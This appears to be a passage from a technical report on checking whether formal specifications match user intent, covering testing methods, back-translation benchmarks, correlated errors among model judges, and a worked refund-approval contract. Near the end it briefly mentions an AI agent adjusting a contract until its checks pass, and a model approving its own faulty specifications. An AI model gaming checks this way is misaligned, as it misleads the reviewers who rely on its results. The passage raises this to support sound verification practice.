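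A weakness of symbolic testing is that the verifier can fail to prove a postcondition that is true, so a failed proof for a changed output doesn't establish that the postcondition is false for that output. Lahiri only changes outputs after the verifier has proved the postcondition for the right one, and he argues that a failure after such a small change probably means the postcondition is false. That seems reasonable for most tasks, but in some the postcondition is hard to prove even for a single value. For example, to prove from the definition that 97 is prime, the verifier has to rule out every divisor between 1 and 97.

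Five changed outputs are also too few to reliably expose a weak specification. If a specification wrongly accepts 10% of changed outputs, the chance that it rejects all of five random ones is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With 15, the chance is still about 21%. Lahiri also points out in a later essay that the changes should resemble mistakes that people or AI systems actually make, which random changes often don't.

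### Which examples to use

Random inputs are a poor way to find a misreading. Both readings of "remove duplicates" give the same result for any list without repetitions. In a list of five random numbers between 1 and 1,000, the chance of a repetition is

1 − 0.999 × 0.998 × 0.997 × 0.996 ≈ 1%.

With 100 such lists, there is still a 37% chance that none contains a repetition, in which case every test passes under either reading. One chosen list, such as [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], is enough to distinguish the two readings. The writer should therefore keep every distinguishing example the user has answered and use it as a test.

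Goldweber and colleagues recommend writing a small proof for each example. For instance, a tester might try to prove that the sorting specification rejects [42, 500] as the result for [42, 1, 500]. If the proof fails, the tester tries to prove that the specification accepts this result. If that succeeds, the specification has a bug. If both proofs fail, the tester has to give the verifier extra hints. The researchers wrote 70 of these proofs for their own small specifications, and only 21 needed hints, averaging 1.7 lines each.

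In QBFT, this method exposed three bugs that had partly hidden each other. Two were in the specification's description of what a dishonest participant can do. It was too strict because it allowed the participant to forward signatures from only some of the messages it had received. It was also too loose because it allowed the participant to send a proposal with honest participants' signatures that it had never received. The third bug was that the specification of the function that creates new blocks left out so much that even an honest participant could send such signatures.

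The system's safety proof succeeded despite these bugs. When Goldweber and colleagues corrected the first one, the proof failed, and they found a concrete case in which the system became unsafe. Asking a question about one message could reveal bugs that a proof of the whole system could not have revealed.

### Contest problems and attempts to break them

Agarwal and colleagues built the largest benchmark of this kind from Codeforces, a programming contest website. For each of its 581 tasks, a model has to write a precondition and a postcondition in Verus. The benchmark uses four kinds of test, shown here for the task of finding the leftmost position of k in a sorted array, with positions starting at 0.

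| Kind of test | Example | What a faithful specification does | Faulty specification that the test exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid input | [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], k = 20 | The precondition accepts it | One that requires strictly increasing numbers |
| Invalid input | [3, 2, 3], k = 2 | The precondition rejects it | One that checks only the array's length |
| Right output | [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], k = 24, result −1 | The postcondition accepts it | One that doesn't allow −1 |
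| Wrong output | [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], k = 20, result 3 | The postcondition rejects it | One that accepts any position of 20 |

Codeforces has official tests for every problem, which supply valid inputs and correct outputs. Most of the invalid inputs and wrong outputs come from "hacks", in which one contestant proposes an input to break another's program after it has passed the official tests. If Codeforces rejects the input as invalid, the input becomes a test for the precondition. If the input is valid and the program gets it wrong, its answer becomes an example of a wrong output.

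These wrong outputs therefore come from real mistakes in programs that looked correct. Random changes can't guarantee that. Hacks exposed faulty specifications that the official tests had missed. On average, each task has 21 invalid inputs, 80 valid ones, 55 wrong outputs and 78 right ones.

Because the verifier handles single values poorly, Agarwal and colleagues extended Verus to turn a specification into ordinary Rust code. Their evaluator first tries to settle each test by proof. If that fails, it runs the code and checks the result.

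Each model had 75 minutes and $2.50 per task. It could run its specification on three sample tests, all of which a specification should accept. The table shows how many tasks each model solved, first counting all four kinds of test and then counting only the tests with valid inputs and right outputs.

| Model | Passed all tests | Passed the valid inputs and right outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
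| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% |

The gap between the columns is the share of specifications that would have looked correct if tested only on right answers. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it was 19 percentage points. One specification accepted pairs of numbers with a common factor, although the problem ruled them out. Another, for a different task, accepted a rectangle that was not the best one.

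Many specifications from the three open models didn't compile, so their low scores partly reflect trouble with Verus rather than a failure to understand the problem. Companies have since released stronger models, so the best score is probably higher by now.

GPT-5.3-Codex could often solve problems that it had failed to specify correctly. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems where the model had written a faulty specification and each input had a single right answer. The model wrote a correct Python program for 153 of them. A program needs only one way to find the answer, while a specification has to separate every right answer from every wrong one.

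They also had GPT-5.3-Codex judge 191 of its own specifications that compiled but had failed at least one test. It approved 49 of them, or 26%. A model that had not written the specifications might do better, since a model that misunderstood a problem once may misunderstand it again. Still, a model's approval is no substitute for running the tests.

Contest problems are carefully worded, so this benchmark mostly measures mistranslation and omission. Its tests are available only because thousands of people took part in the contests. A hospital that specifies a new alarm system has no archive of hacks, but its nurses and engineers could suggest inputs that might break the system, and it has records of what went wrong with the old one.

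### Linking each test to part of the requirement

When a specification fails a test, somebody has to work out which part to change. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriSpecGen, a system that records which part of the requirement each test belongs to.

A language model first splits the description into short statements that each express one property. For "find the most frequent element", the statements could be that the list isn't empty, that no element occurs more often than the result, and that a fixed rule decides ties. The model then writes valid and invalid inputs for each statement. A reference program supplies the correct outputs, and the model alters some of them to produce wrong ones.

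Suppose the first specification in Lean leaves out the rule for ties. For the list [1, 2], it accepts either number, so a test that checks whether it rejects the wrong one fails. VeriSpecGen can trace this test to the statement about ties and asks the model to repair only that part of the postcondition. Once all the tests pass, the model tries to write new ones that break the specification. Any that do are added to the test set, and the repairs continue.

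With Claude Opus 4.5, the system scored 86.6% on the specification tasks of Verina, a benchmark in Lean. Across several models, it outperformed simpler methods by up to 31.8 percentage points. When Ye and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, removing the split into short statements reduced performance the most.

The links are also useful without AI, because a writer who lists each statement in a requirement next to its tests can see at once which statements have no test. In the contest benchmark, the precondition and the postcondition each had dozens of tests, but nobody could tell from the counts alone whether any test covered ties.

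VeriSpecGen's reference program is a weak point. A language model writes it when the task doesn't supply one. Ye and colleagues use the program only to label outputs and don't derive the specification from its code, which avoids the direct copying that Wang and colleagues found. But a misreading in the program would still produce wrong labels. For example, if it wrongly keeps one copy of each duplicate, the tests will require the specification to do the same.

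### Comparing with a trusted specification

If somebody already has a specification they trust, they can compare a new one with it for all inputs at once. Let R be the trusted specification. The new specification S is equivalent to it if

∀x, y: S(x, y) ↔ R(x, y).

Two Lean benchmarks from 2025 rely on trusted, human-written specifications. CLEVER, by Thakur and colleagues, hides the trusted specification from the model and requires a proof that the model's version is equivalent to it. This standard is strict because a proof leaves no untested cases, but it also penalizes models for being bad at proofs. For example, "no number from 2 to n − 1 divides n" and "no number from 2 to √n divides n" both define prime numbers for n ≥ 2, but a model that writes one when the benchmark has the other must prove that they are equivalent.

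Verina, whose lead author also led the work on VeriSpecGen, instead measures separately whether a specification accepts too much or too little. It can test a specification on concrete values, much as Lahiri does, so a model doesn't have to find a general proof. Separate measurements also give more information when a specification is wrong. Lahiri objects to a single equivalence test because a specification with one small gap would fail it just as one that accepts everything would.

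Comparing a specification with a trusted one is a good way to measure models, but it seldom helps with a new requirement, because anyone who had a trusted specification would use it. It helps when somebody rewrites or simplifies a specification that users have already approved, or when experts have formalized the same thing before. For example, people writing their own formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis can compare it with Mathlib's.

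Trusted specifications can also be wrong. The computer scientist Ilya Sergey and his colleagues looked for weak specifications with property-based testing, in which a tool generates many inputs and checks whether a stated property holds for each. According to the announcement of Proofs and Intuitions' *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, they found that around 10% of the published, human-written specifications in widely cited benchmarks were too weak. A model could then write a better specification than the benchmark's and still fail when the two are compared.

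### Tests that share the misreading

Suppose the user wants every repeated number removed, so that [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] becomes [1, 3, 4]. The table shows the results four tests would give for a faithful specification and three faulty ones. The weak specification requires only that every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input.

| Test | Faithful | Impossible precondition | Too weak | Keeps one copy |
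|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can any input satisfy the precondition? | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Does the verifier reject a program that always returns the empty list? | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Examples with [1, 3, 4] as the right output and [ ] as a wrong one | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Examples with [1, 2, 3, 4] as the right output and [ ] as a wrong one | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |

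In the last row, whoever wrote the tests misread the requirement, so the specification that keeps one copy passes and the faithful one fails. A specification writer who trusted these tests would change the correct specification to match them, making it wrong, and more tests by the same person would only make the result look more convincing.

The best source of expected outputs is the user. If she has time for only a few, the specification writer should choose inputs on which plausible readings of her request differ, and ask her for the results before showing her what the specification accepts. If she isn't available, somebody who hasn't seen the formal specification can work out the results from her original words. Examples that predate the specification are also valuable, such as last year's invoices or the outputs of the system being replaced, as long as users were happy with them.

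## Translating a specification back into plain language

Each test checks a specification on one case. The writer can also check the whole specification by *back-translation*, which means translating it back into plain language and comparing the result with the requirement. A language model can produce the translation in seconds, and a user who can't read formulas can read it.

Back-translation hides the requirement from the model that reads the specification, to try to avoid biasing its reading. Showing a model both and asking whether they match would be simpler, but a model that has just read "sort a list" is primed to see a specification of sorting and may overlook what is missing. This may be one reason why GPT-5.3-Codex approved about a quarter of its own faulty specifications in the contest benchmark.

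### Comparing texts and comparing formulas

There are two ways to use the description. A *text comparison* needs two model calls:

1. A model that has not seen the requirement describes the specification in English.
2. Another model compares this description with the requirement and decides whether both guarantee the same thing.

A *round trip* ends with formulas instead:

1. A model formalizes the requirement as S₁.
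2. A model describes S₁ in English without seeing the requirement.
3. A model formalizes this description as S₂.
4. A solver checks whether S₁ and S₂ are equivalent.

The solver's comparison is exact, whereas a model comparing two texts can miss a difference. But a small Dafny function called remove_front shows a serious weakness in the round trip.

The function should remove the front element from an array a and return the result as c. Its precondition is that a isn't empty, and its postcondition is

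a[0..a.Length − 1] == c[..]

In Dafny, a[0..n] means the elements at positions 0 to n − 1, so c must contain every element of a except the last. For [5, 7, 9], the user expects [7, 9] but the specification requires [5, 7], so a program that drops the last element passes verification.

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a text comparison on this function. The describing model wrote that c contains "all elements except the last one", and the judging model flagged a mismatch with the requirement, which was to remove the first. The describing model was given the function's name, which hints at the requirement, but still described the formula correctly.

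A round trip would probably miss this mistake. Formalizing "all elements except the last one" gives the same postcondition, so the solver would find the two versions equivalent. Steps 2 and 3 never use the requirement, so if the models translate perfectly in those steps, even a wrong specification passes.

### Clover

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) used back-translation as one of six checks. The tool checks a program, its formal specification and its *docstring* (a short description in ordinary language) against one another. For the back-translation check, GPT-4 described the specification without seeing the docstring, and a separate call decided whether the two texts described the same behaviour.

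In another check, GPT-4 formalized the docstring from scratch, and Dafny then tried to prove the new specification equivalent to the existing one. Unlike a round trip, this check starts from the requirement, so it could catch the mistake in remove_front.

Sun and colleagues tested the tool on CloverBench, which at the time had 60 small Dafny programs, each with four defective versions. All the defective versions verify. The table shows how many of these each check rejected in one attempt.

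| Changed part | Rejected by text comparison | Rejected by fresh formalization |
|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 42 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
| Specification | 24 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Specification and docstring | 24 of 60 | 44 of 60 |
| Specification and program | 42 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| None (correct version) | 0 of 60 | 9 of 60 |

The text comparison was lenient because GPT-4 often didn't notice when one text left out or added information. Fresh formalization was stricter, but some of its rejections happened because GPT-4 wrote invalid Dafny. Together, the six checks accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs and none of the 240 defective ones. With ten attempts per check, they accepted 52 correct programs and still no defective ones. These are textbook programs, so larger software would probably be harder to judge.

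### What claimcheck measured

Unlike Sun and colleagues, Amster and colleagues compared back-translation with a *direct judge*, a model that sees both the requirement and the specification. They used 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal version of it. Of these, 362 are in Dafny and come from a slightly larger release of CloverBench. The rest are Putnam mathematics competition problems formalized in the proof assistants Lean (1,296 pairs), Isabelle (920) and Rocq (656).

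Researchers usually create faulty pairs by editing correct ones, so a judge can score well by noticing which formulas look edited, without understanding them. To prevent this, Amster and colleagues included 1,029 pairs, about a third of the total, in which they rewrote the formal version without changing its meaning. Some rewrites add "and true" or a double negation, and others merge two conditions into one. These pairs count as faithful, so a judge that rejects every unusual-looking formula gets them wrong.

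Amster and colleagues used Dafny and Lean to prove each rewrite in those languages equivalent to the original. For Isabelle and Rocq, they relied on rules that hold for any statement P, such as P ↔ ¬¬P.

The faulty pairs include negated theorems, changed numbers and weakened postconditions. All 182 faulty Dafny pairs verify, so a judge can't learn anything about them from the proof.

Amster and colleagues scored each method by its average recall, which is the mean of the share of faithful pairs it accepts and the share of faulty pairs it rejects. A judge that accepted everything would score 50%. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote claimcheck's descriptions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared them with the requirements. Sonnet was also the direct judge, once with a plain question and once with the list of harmless rewrites and common errors that claimcheck's judge receives.

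| Language | Direct judge | Direct judge with list | claimcheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | 79.7% | 83.2% | 87.9% |
| Isabelle | 81.5% | 85.3% | 91.3% |
| Rocq | 79.6% | 83.0% | 88.0% |
| Dafny | 84.0% | 88.9% | 93.1% |

The direct judge with the list is the fairer comparison because it has the same information as claimcheck. Claimcheck scored 4.2 to 6.0 percentage points higher.

Most of the gain came from accepting more of the faithful specifications. But in verification, accepting a faulty specification is usually a worse mistake than rejecting a faithful one, and on Lean, claimcheck accepted faulty ones more often. The next table separates the two kinds of error. Some of its figures follow from the published averages, and the last column assumes that half of all specifications are faithful.

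| Method | Faithful accepted | Faulty accepted | Chance that an accepted specification is faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean, direct judge with list | 70.5% | 4.1% | 95% |
| Lean, claimcheck | 87.4% | 11.6% | 88% |
| Dafny, direct judge with list | 85.6% | 7.7% | 92% |
| Dafny, claimcheck | 91.7% | 5.5% | 94% |

On Lean, the direct judge's approval was therefore more reliable than claimcheck's, even though its average was lower. One possible reason is that the Lean pairs include 343 subtle faults, such as a changed number or < in place of ≤, which can be lost in an English description. The faults in Isabelle and Rocq are mostly negated theorems, which Amster and colleagues call the easiest defect in the benchmark to catch.

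Letting the describing model see the requirement lowered average recall by only 0.8 to 3.0 points, but it lowered the share of faulty pairs that claimcheck rejected by 6.0 to 8.8 points. The description apparently drifts towards what the user asked for, so hiding the requirement is worthwhile. Showing the specification to the judging model as well lowered average recall by 1.4 to 4.5 points, mainly because the judge then rejected more faithful pairs.

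The benefit also depends on the judge. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, average recall on Lean rose from 54.7%, barely better than guessing, to 82.2%. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest of the four judges, already scored between 91.4% and 94.8% when asked directly. Its score with claimcheck was within a point of its score when asked directly with the list.

These comparisons used the weaker variant of claimcheck, in which the judge also sees the specification, so the best variant might have kept a small lead. Still, Gemini with a plain question beat Sonnet with claimcheck on three of the four languages. Anyone who can afford a better judge should probably try one before adding a second step.

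### Why other studies disagree

Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Mathesis*, found that back-translation did worse than a direct judge. They had DeepSeek-V3 evaluate Lean versions of problems from China's college entrance exam and compared its verdicts with people's. They scored each method by

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision here most naturally means the share of accepted statements that are faithful, and recall the share of faithful statements that the method accepts. The direct judge had 73% precision and 100% recall (F1 0.85). Back-translation had 93% precision but only 50% recall (F1 0.65).

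Part of the conflict with claimcheck comes from the choice of score. Suppose the test had 100 statements, of which 70 were faithful. The published precision and recall would then mean roughly the following:

| | Direct judge | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful statements accepted | 70 of 70 | 35 of 70 |
| Faulty statements accepted | 26 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Published F1 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Average recall | 57% | 70% |

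F1 does not count correct rejections of faulty statements, so it favours a judge that accepts nearly everything. Back-translation would score higher on average recall if more than about 60% of the statements were faithful. With fewer, the direct judge would score higher on both measures.

But the score can't explain why back-translation accepted more faithful specifications than the direct judge in claimcheck, but half as many in Yu and colleagues' test. The instructions may be part of the reason. Claimcheck tells the describing model to leave out structure that carries no meaning, and gives the judge a list of harmless differences. A judge without such help may reject a correct formula because its description is worded differently from the requirement.

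The tests also differ. Amster and colleagues made their faulty specifications by editing correct ones, while Yu and colleagues used mistakes that models had made on long exam problems. Those mistakes are closer to what a writer will meet in practice, but DeepSeek-V3 is much older than the models in claimcheck.

*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) describes Monty, a tool that translates English statements about Java methods into conditions that a program can check as it runs. An early version tested whether the back-translation was equivalent to the original statement, but this test was also too sensitive to differences in phrasing.

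Monty now compares the two texts to check that the description covers every clause of the requirement and adds nothing new. It repeats the comparison eight times and averages the scores. In one example, the requirement stated that an element added to a list at a valid index should then be at that index. One candidate formula covered only indexes below the old size of the list. The description showed that this formula left out adding an element at the end, and the formula got a low score.

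Liu and colleagues measured how often each method gives a correct formula a higher score than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. On about 220 of their 541 tasks, all three methods were weak: the direct judge scored 0.622, simple back-translation 0.610 and Monty's clause-by-clause method 0.659. On the 20 tasks with deliberately faulty code, Monty's method scored 0.510, no better than chance, though that set is very small.

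Yu and colleagues also got their best results by comparing part by part, but without back-translation. Their LeanScorer has a model list the conditions and conclusions of a problem and rate how well the formal statement matches each one. A single major mismatch fails the statement. This method raised F1 to 0.92, and *FormalRx* (2026) reports comparable results from a reproduction. LeanScorer still occasionally passed theorems whose conclusion was just "True", which anyone can prove without solving the problem.

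Overall, back-translation isn't reliably better than asking a good model directly. It seems most useful when the available judge is weak, and when the comparison goes part by part and ignores harmless differences in wording.

### A round trip through Texas law

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tested the round trip on 227 rules from Texas law, 150 on traffic and 77 on hunting, fishing and wildlife. Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 did the translations, and an SMT solver compared the formulas.

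On the first pass, the two formulas were equivalent for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. When they differed, a model judged which step had changed the meaning, repaired that step and redid the later ones. After up to three rounds, 79% to 86% of the rules passed. When Claude diagnosed the errors in GPT-5.2's translations, 91% of the traffic rules and 95% of the wildlife rules passed.

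To test whether rules that passed the solver's check matched their descriptions better than rules that failed, Amrollahi and colleagues had a small language model compare each rule with its description. After the repair step, the model found a contradiction or an unrelated meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as often among rules that failed as among those that passed. But it found such problems in about 16% of the rules that passed. The small model makes mistakes too, so these figures are rough.

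One of the researchers also read 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing the solver's verdicts, and judged 13 of the 14 passing formulas and 8 of the 11 failing ones faithful. The other four each had a detail wrong. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that many failures are false alarms caused by a bad description or a bad second formalization.

Amrollahi and colleagues warn that the loop can settle on a wrong meaning. Suppose a rule bans parking near a fire hydrant unless the driver stays in the car. If the first formula leaves out the exception, an accurate description of that formula will leave it out too, and so will the second formula. The solver then finds the two formulas equivalent, even though both are wrong.

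Repair can also raise the pass rate without improving the specification. More than half of Claude's diagnoses placed the error in the last translation, and repairing that step rewrites only the second formula. This removes a false alarm if the diagnosis is correct, but if it is wrong, the repair can make the second formula agree with a faulty original. The researcher diagnosed the 11 failing rules by hand and placed the error in the same step as the model in only 7 cases.

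### When the description repeats the ambiguity

Most of these tests used requirements with one intended meaning. Clover assumes that the docstring determines a single output for every input, and Sun and colleagues set aside two programs from another collection because their docstrings were too imprecise. An ambiguous requirement is harder to check this way, because the plain-language description can repeat the ambiguous words and hide which meaning the specification's writer chose.

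Take the requirement that the dialysis fluid's temperature T must be "between 33 and 40 °C", which models had formalized in several ways. Suppose the user would accept exactly 33 °C and exactly 40 °C, but the formula is 33 < T < 40. A model might describe it like this:

*The temperature must be between 33 and 40 °C.*

The judge compares two nearly identical sentences and approves the formula. It would also approve 33 ≤ T ≤ 40, because the same sentence describes both formulas.

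A round trip doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on the model's default reading rather than the user's intent. If the model usually takes "between" to include the limits, the second formula will be 33 ≤ T ≤ 40, and the solver will report a difference. If the model usually excludes them, the wrong formula, 33 < T < 40, will pass.

Text comparison can also miss omissions. One of Monty's candidate formulas for adding an element to a list got a perfect score from the comparison, but it caused an error when the element was null, Java's value for "nothing". Neither the requirement nor the description mentioned null, so the texts matched. A tool that generates test inputs found the error.

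The writer can make such choices visible by telling the describing model to:

- state for every limit whether the limit itself is allowed,
- explain what the program may do when the condition of an "if" is false,
- say whether order and repetition matter in a list, and what happens with an empty one,
- explain what each variable stands for, such as a measured temperature or the operator's setting,
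- avoid words such as "between", "until", "after", "only" and "duplicates" unless an explanation follows,
- give an accepted and a rejected example for every choice.

The table applies these instructions to four formalizations from earlier examples.

| Formalization | Description that hides the choice | Description that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| 33 < T < 40 | The temperature is between 33 and 40 °C. | The temperature is above 33 °C and below 40 °C. It may be 33.1 °C but not 33 °C, and 39.9 °C but not 40 °C. |
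| valid ↔ day < 5 June | The voucher is valid until 5 June. | The last valid day is 4 June. The shop must refuse the voucher on 5 June. |
| cost ≥ 50 → free | Delivery is free if the order costs at least €50. | Delivery must be free from €50 upwards. Below that, the shop may charge or not, so a €10 order may have free delivery. |
| One copy of each number stays | The function removes duplicates. | Each number stays in the list once. [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] becomes [1, 2, 3, 4], not [1, 3, 4]. |

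A model can get the examples wrong, so a tool should check each one against the formula. For the temperature, it only has to substitute T = 33 and T = 40. For a function, the verifier can test a fixed input and output, as in Lahiri's symbolic testing. If the formula and the example disagree, the model must correct the description before anyone relies on it.

The judge also needs a third answer, "the requirement leaves this open", besides "same" and "different". "The temperature may not be exactly 33 °C" neither contradicts "between 33 and 40 °C" nor follows from it. A judge that can give only the other two answers may approve the writer's choice without mentioning it, or reject a reading that the words allow. The third answer lets the judge pass the example on to the user.

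Liu and colleagues' Monty does something similar for words such as "positive", which people use for both x > 0 and x ≥ 0. It keeps the best-scoring formula that the code satisfies in tests and the best-scoring formula that the code violates. If both score well enough, it asks the user about a case where the two formulas differ. But only 15 of the 541 tasks led to such a question with a correct formula among the two options. The user's answers also came from a program with access to the right answer, which stood in for a real user.

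None of these studies tested whether explicit descriptions help people or models notice a wrong reading. Explicit descriptions will also be longer, and a user who has to read a page about every requirement may start to skim. It is probably better to give the judge the full description and show the user only the points her requirement left open, each with its example.

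## Deciding that a specification has been checked enough

Every method of checking a specification can miss a misreading, so someone has to decide when to stop checking and accept the result. Suppose an online shop has ordered a verified refund program, and a reviewer must accept or refuse it. The shop owner's requirement is one sentence: "Refunds over 500 dollars need a manager's approval."

### From the sentence to a contract

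The reviewer starts by listing what the sentence leaves open.

| Open choice | One reading | Another reading | Distinguishing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has to exceed $500 | Each refund separately | All refunds on an order together | Two refunds of $300 on one order, with no approval |
| Exactly $500 | Needs no approval | Needs approval | One refund of $500, with no approval |
| Time of approval | Before payment | Before or after payment | A $600 refund that the shop pays on Monday and a manager approves on Tuesday |

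The choices combine into eight readings, and each gives a different set of verdicts on the three examples, so the owner's verdicts show which reading she means. If she means that each individual refund of more than $500 needs approval beforehand, she will allow the first two examples and forbid the third.

The reviewer shows her the examples before any formula. Suppose she forbids the first, because clerks could otherwise split a large refund into small ones. She allows the second and forbids the third. The rule therefore applies when an order's refunds total more than $500, and it requires approval before payment.

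Let a be the new refund and T the total already refunded on the order, both in whole cents. A first attempt at the postcondition might be

pay → (T + a ≤ 50,000 ∨ approved).

This has the right reading but is too weak, because a program that refuses every refund satisfies it. Simply replacing → with ↔ would make it wrong in another way, since the program would have to pay refunds that the shop's other rules forbid, such as one for an item the customer never returned. The final contract is:

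- Precondition: a > 0 and T ≥ 0
- Postcondition: pay ↔ (valid ∧ (T + a ≤ 50,000 ∨ approved))

Here "valid" means that the shop's other refund rules allow the refund. "Approved" means that, when the program decides, the records show that a manager other than the requester approved this refund for this amount. Without the words "for this amount", a clerk could get approval for $510 and then change the refund to $5,000. The owner hasn't decided whether managers may approve refunds they request themselves, so for now the program doesn't count such approvals.

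The owner can check the contract through concrete cases, and the verifier can confirm that the formula agrees with each one. All the refunds below are valid under the other rules.

| Already refunded on the order | New refund | Approval before payment | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $500 | None | Pay |
| $0 | $500.01 | None | Refuse |
| $300 | $200 | None | Pay |
| $300 | $300 | None | Refuse |
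| $300 | $300 | For $300 | Pay |
| $0 | $5,000 | For $510 | Refuse |

### How much a second check adds

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a specification rests on a misreading. One check misses 30% of misreadings, a better one misses 10%, and both always pass a faithful specification. If the checks err independently, the chance that a specification is wrong and passes both is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.006. The chance that it is faithful, and therefore passes, is 0.8. The share of accepted specifications that are wrong is then

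0.006 / (0.8 + 0.006) ≈ 0.7%.

If the weaker check also misses everything the better one misses, the share is 0.02 / (0.8 + 0.02), or about 2.4%, the same as with the better check alone.

| Share of the better check's misses that the weaker check also misses | Accepted specifications that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 30% (independent) | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.2% |
| 100% | 2.4% |

A mediocre check of a different kind can therefore be worth more than a good check with the same blind spots.

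The reviewer can compare the cost of another check with the loss it is likely to prevent, as when deciding whether to ask another question. Suppose a misreading would cost the shop $20,000, and a contract that has passed the better check still has a 2.4% chance of being wrong. An independent second check that catches 70% of such errors would save about $340 on average, so it is worth running if it costs less than that. If the second check catches only errors that the first also catches, it saves nothing.

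Real checks also reject some faithful specifications. If each of the two checks independently rejected 20% of faithful specifications, 64% would pass both. The chance that a specification is faithful and passes both checks would fall from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.512. The share of accepted specifications that are wrong would rise from 0.74% to 0.006 / (0.512 + 0.006), or 1.16%.

Rerunning the checks until they pass makes a wrong contract more likely to be accepted, because a model acting as judge may give a different verdict each time. If a wrong contract has a 3% chance of passing both checks on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is about 26%. The reviewer should ask how many attempts it took to pass and what changed between them.

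### Why similar checks miss the same misreading

When the same model writes the tests, describes the formula and judges the description, it may follow the same default reading each time. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) gives an idea of how little extra copies can add. In that study, the errors of agents running the same model had a correlation of about 0.68. By the usual formula for averaging equally good forecasters, N forecasters with correlation ρ are worth

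N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For ten agents, that is about 1.4. A market of ten honest agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% of a single agent.

Checking a specification with a model from another company gives only limited protection, because different models can often make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. When one model's answers were used to grade the others, weaker models scored too high, because wrong answers that matched the grader's own were marked correct. Similarly,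 a judge model that misreads "over 500 dollars" as a limit on each refund would approve a contract with the same mistake.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even stronger overlap between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose errors on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Part of this is unavoidable, because when something unlikely happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) also notes that two models may succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones without otherwise depending on each other, so the amount of "excess" agreement depends on the baseline. The cause of the overlap hardly matters to the reviewer, since the wrong contract still gets through if two judges miss a misreading because the sentence is hard.

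These studies used forecasting, multiple-choice and résumé-rating tasks, so their figures may not hold for specification checks. They still give good reason not to assume independence.

People have the same problem, since a programmer who misreads the limit will write tests that contain the same mistake. In *A Practical Approach for Aircraft Systems Requirements Validation in Compliance with ARP4754*, Turco, Zanetti and colleagues describe how Leonardo Helicopters divided the work on requirements for the flight controls of its AW609 tiltrotor. Less experienced engineers prepared the requirements, because they were less influenced by what they already knew and asked more questions. More experienced engineers then reviewed them independently.

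For the refund contract, the best combination of checks is probably the owner's answers to the examples, a fresh formalization by a model given only her sentence, and a comparison with past refunds she was happy with. Each check uses a different source for the right answer. Five more reviews by the model that wrote the contract would be easier to get but much less useful.

### What the acceptance record should contain

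A year later, people may not remember why the limit applies to the whole order, so the reviewer needs to keep a short record that someone else can question. The entries below continue the invented example.

| Entry | Refund contract |
|---|---|
| Original words | "Refunds over 500 dollars need a manager's approval." |
| Reading chosen | Total refunds on the order, above $500, approval before payment |
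| Who chose it | The owner, using three examples, before seeing the formula |
| Readings rejected | Each refund separately; approval at exactly $500; approval after payment |
| Assumptions | All amounts are in US dollars. T includes every earlier refund on the order. The program handles refunds on the same order one at a time. The staff list correctly identifies managers. |
| Left unspecified | How quickly a manager must respond; what message the clerk sees after a refusal |
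| Not yet decided | Whether managers may approve their own requests; the program refuses them until the owner decides |
| Checks and results | The first version allowed a program that refuses everything; the final version doesn't. All six example cases agree with the final version. One of two fresh formalizations applied the limit to each refund, and the owner's answer ruled that out. |
| Proof | The exact versions of the contract, program and verifier |

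The assumptions need to be checked as carefully as the formula. If two clerks request $300 refunds on the same order at the same moment, the program might read T = 0 for each request and pay both. Each decision would satisfy the contract, but the customer would get $600 without approval. Somebody has to confirm that the payment system prevents this.

The record should also include failed checks and the reason for each repair. Otherwise, "all checks passed" could describe a contract that passed the first time or one that an AI agent adjusted until it passed.

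Even if the proof succeeds, the reviewer should refuse the result if nobody with authority over refunds chose the interpretation, if nobody is responsible for an important assumption, or if a check failed and nobody can explain why. An unspecified detail is acceptable if the owner has agreed that any behaviour will do.

### What safety and security standards ask for

Aviation standards separate validating the requirements from verifying the design. ARP4754A is a guideline from the standards organization SAE for developing aircraft and their systems. In *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011), the US Federal Aviation Administration accepts it as one way to show compliance. The revised edition, SAE's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), still covers both tasks.

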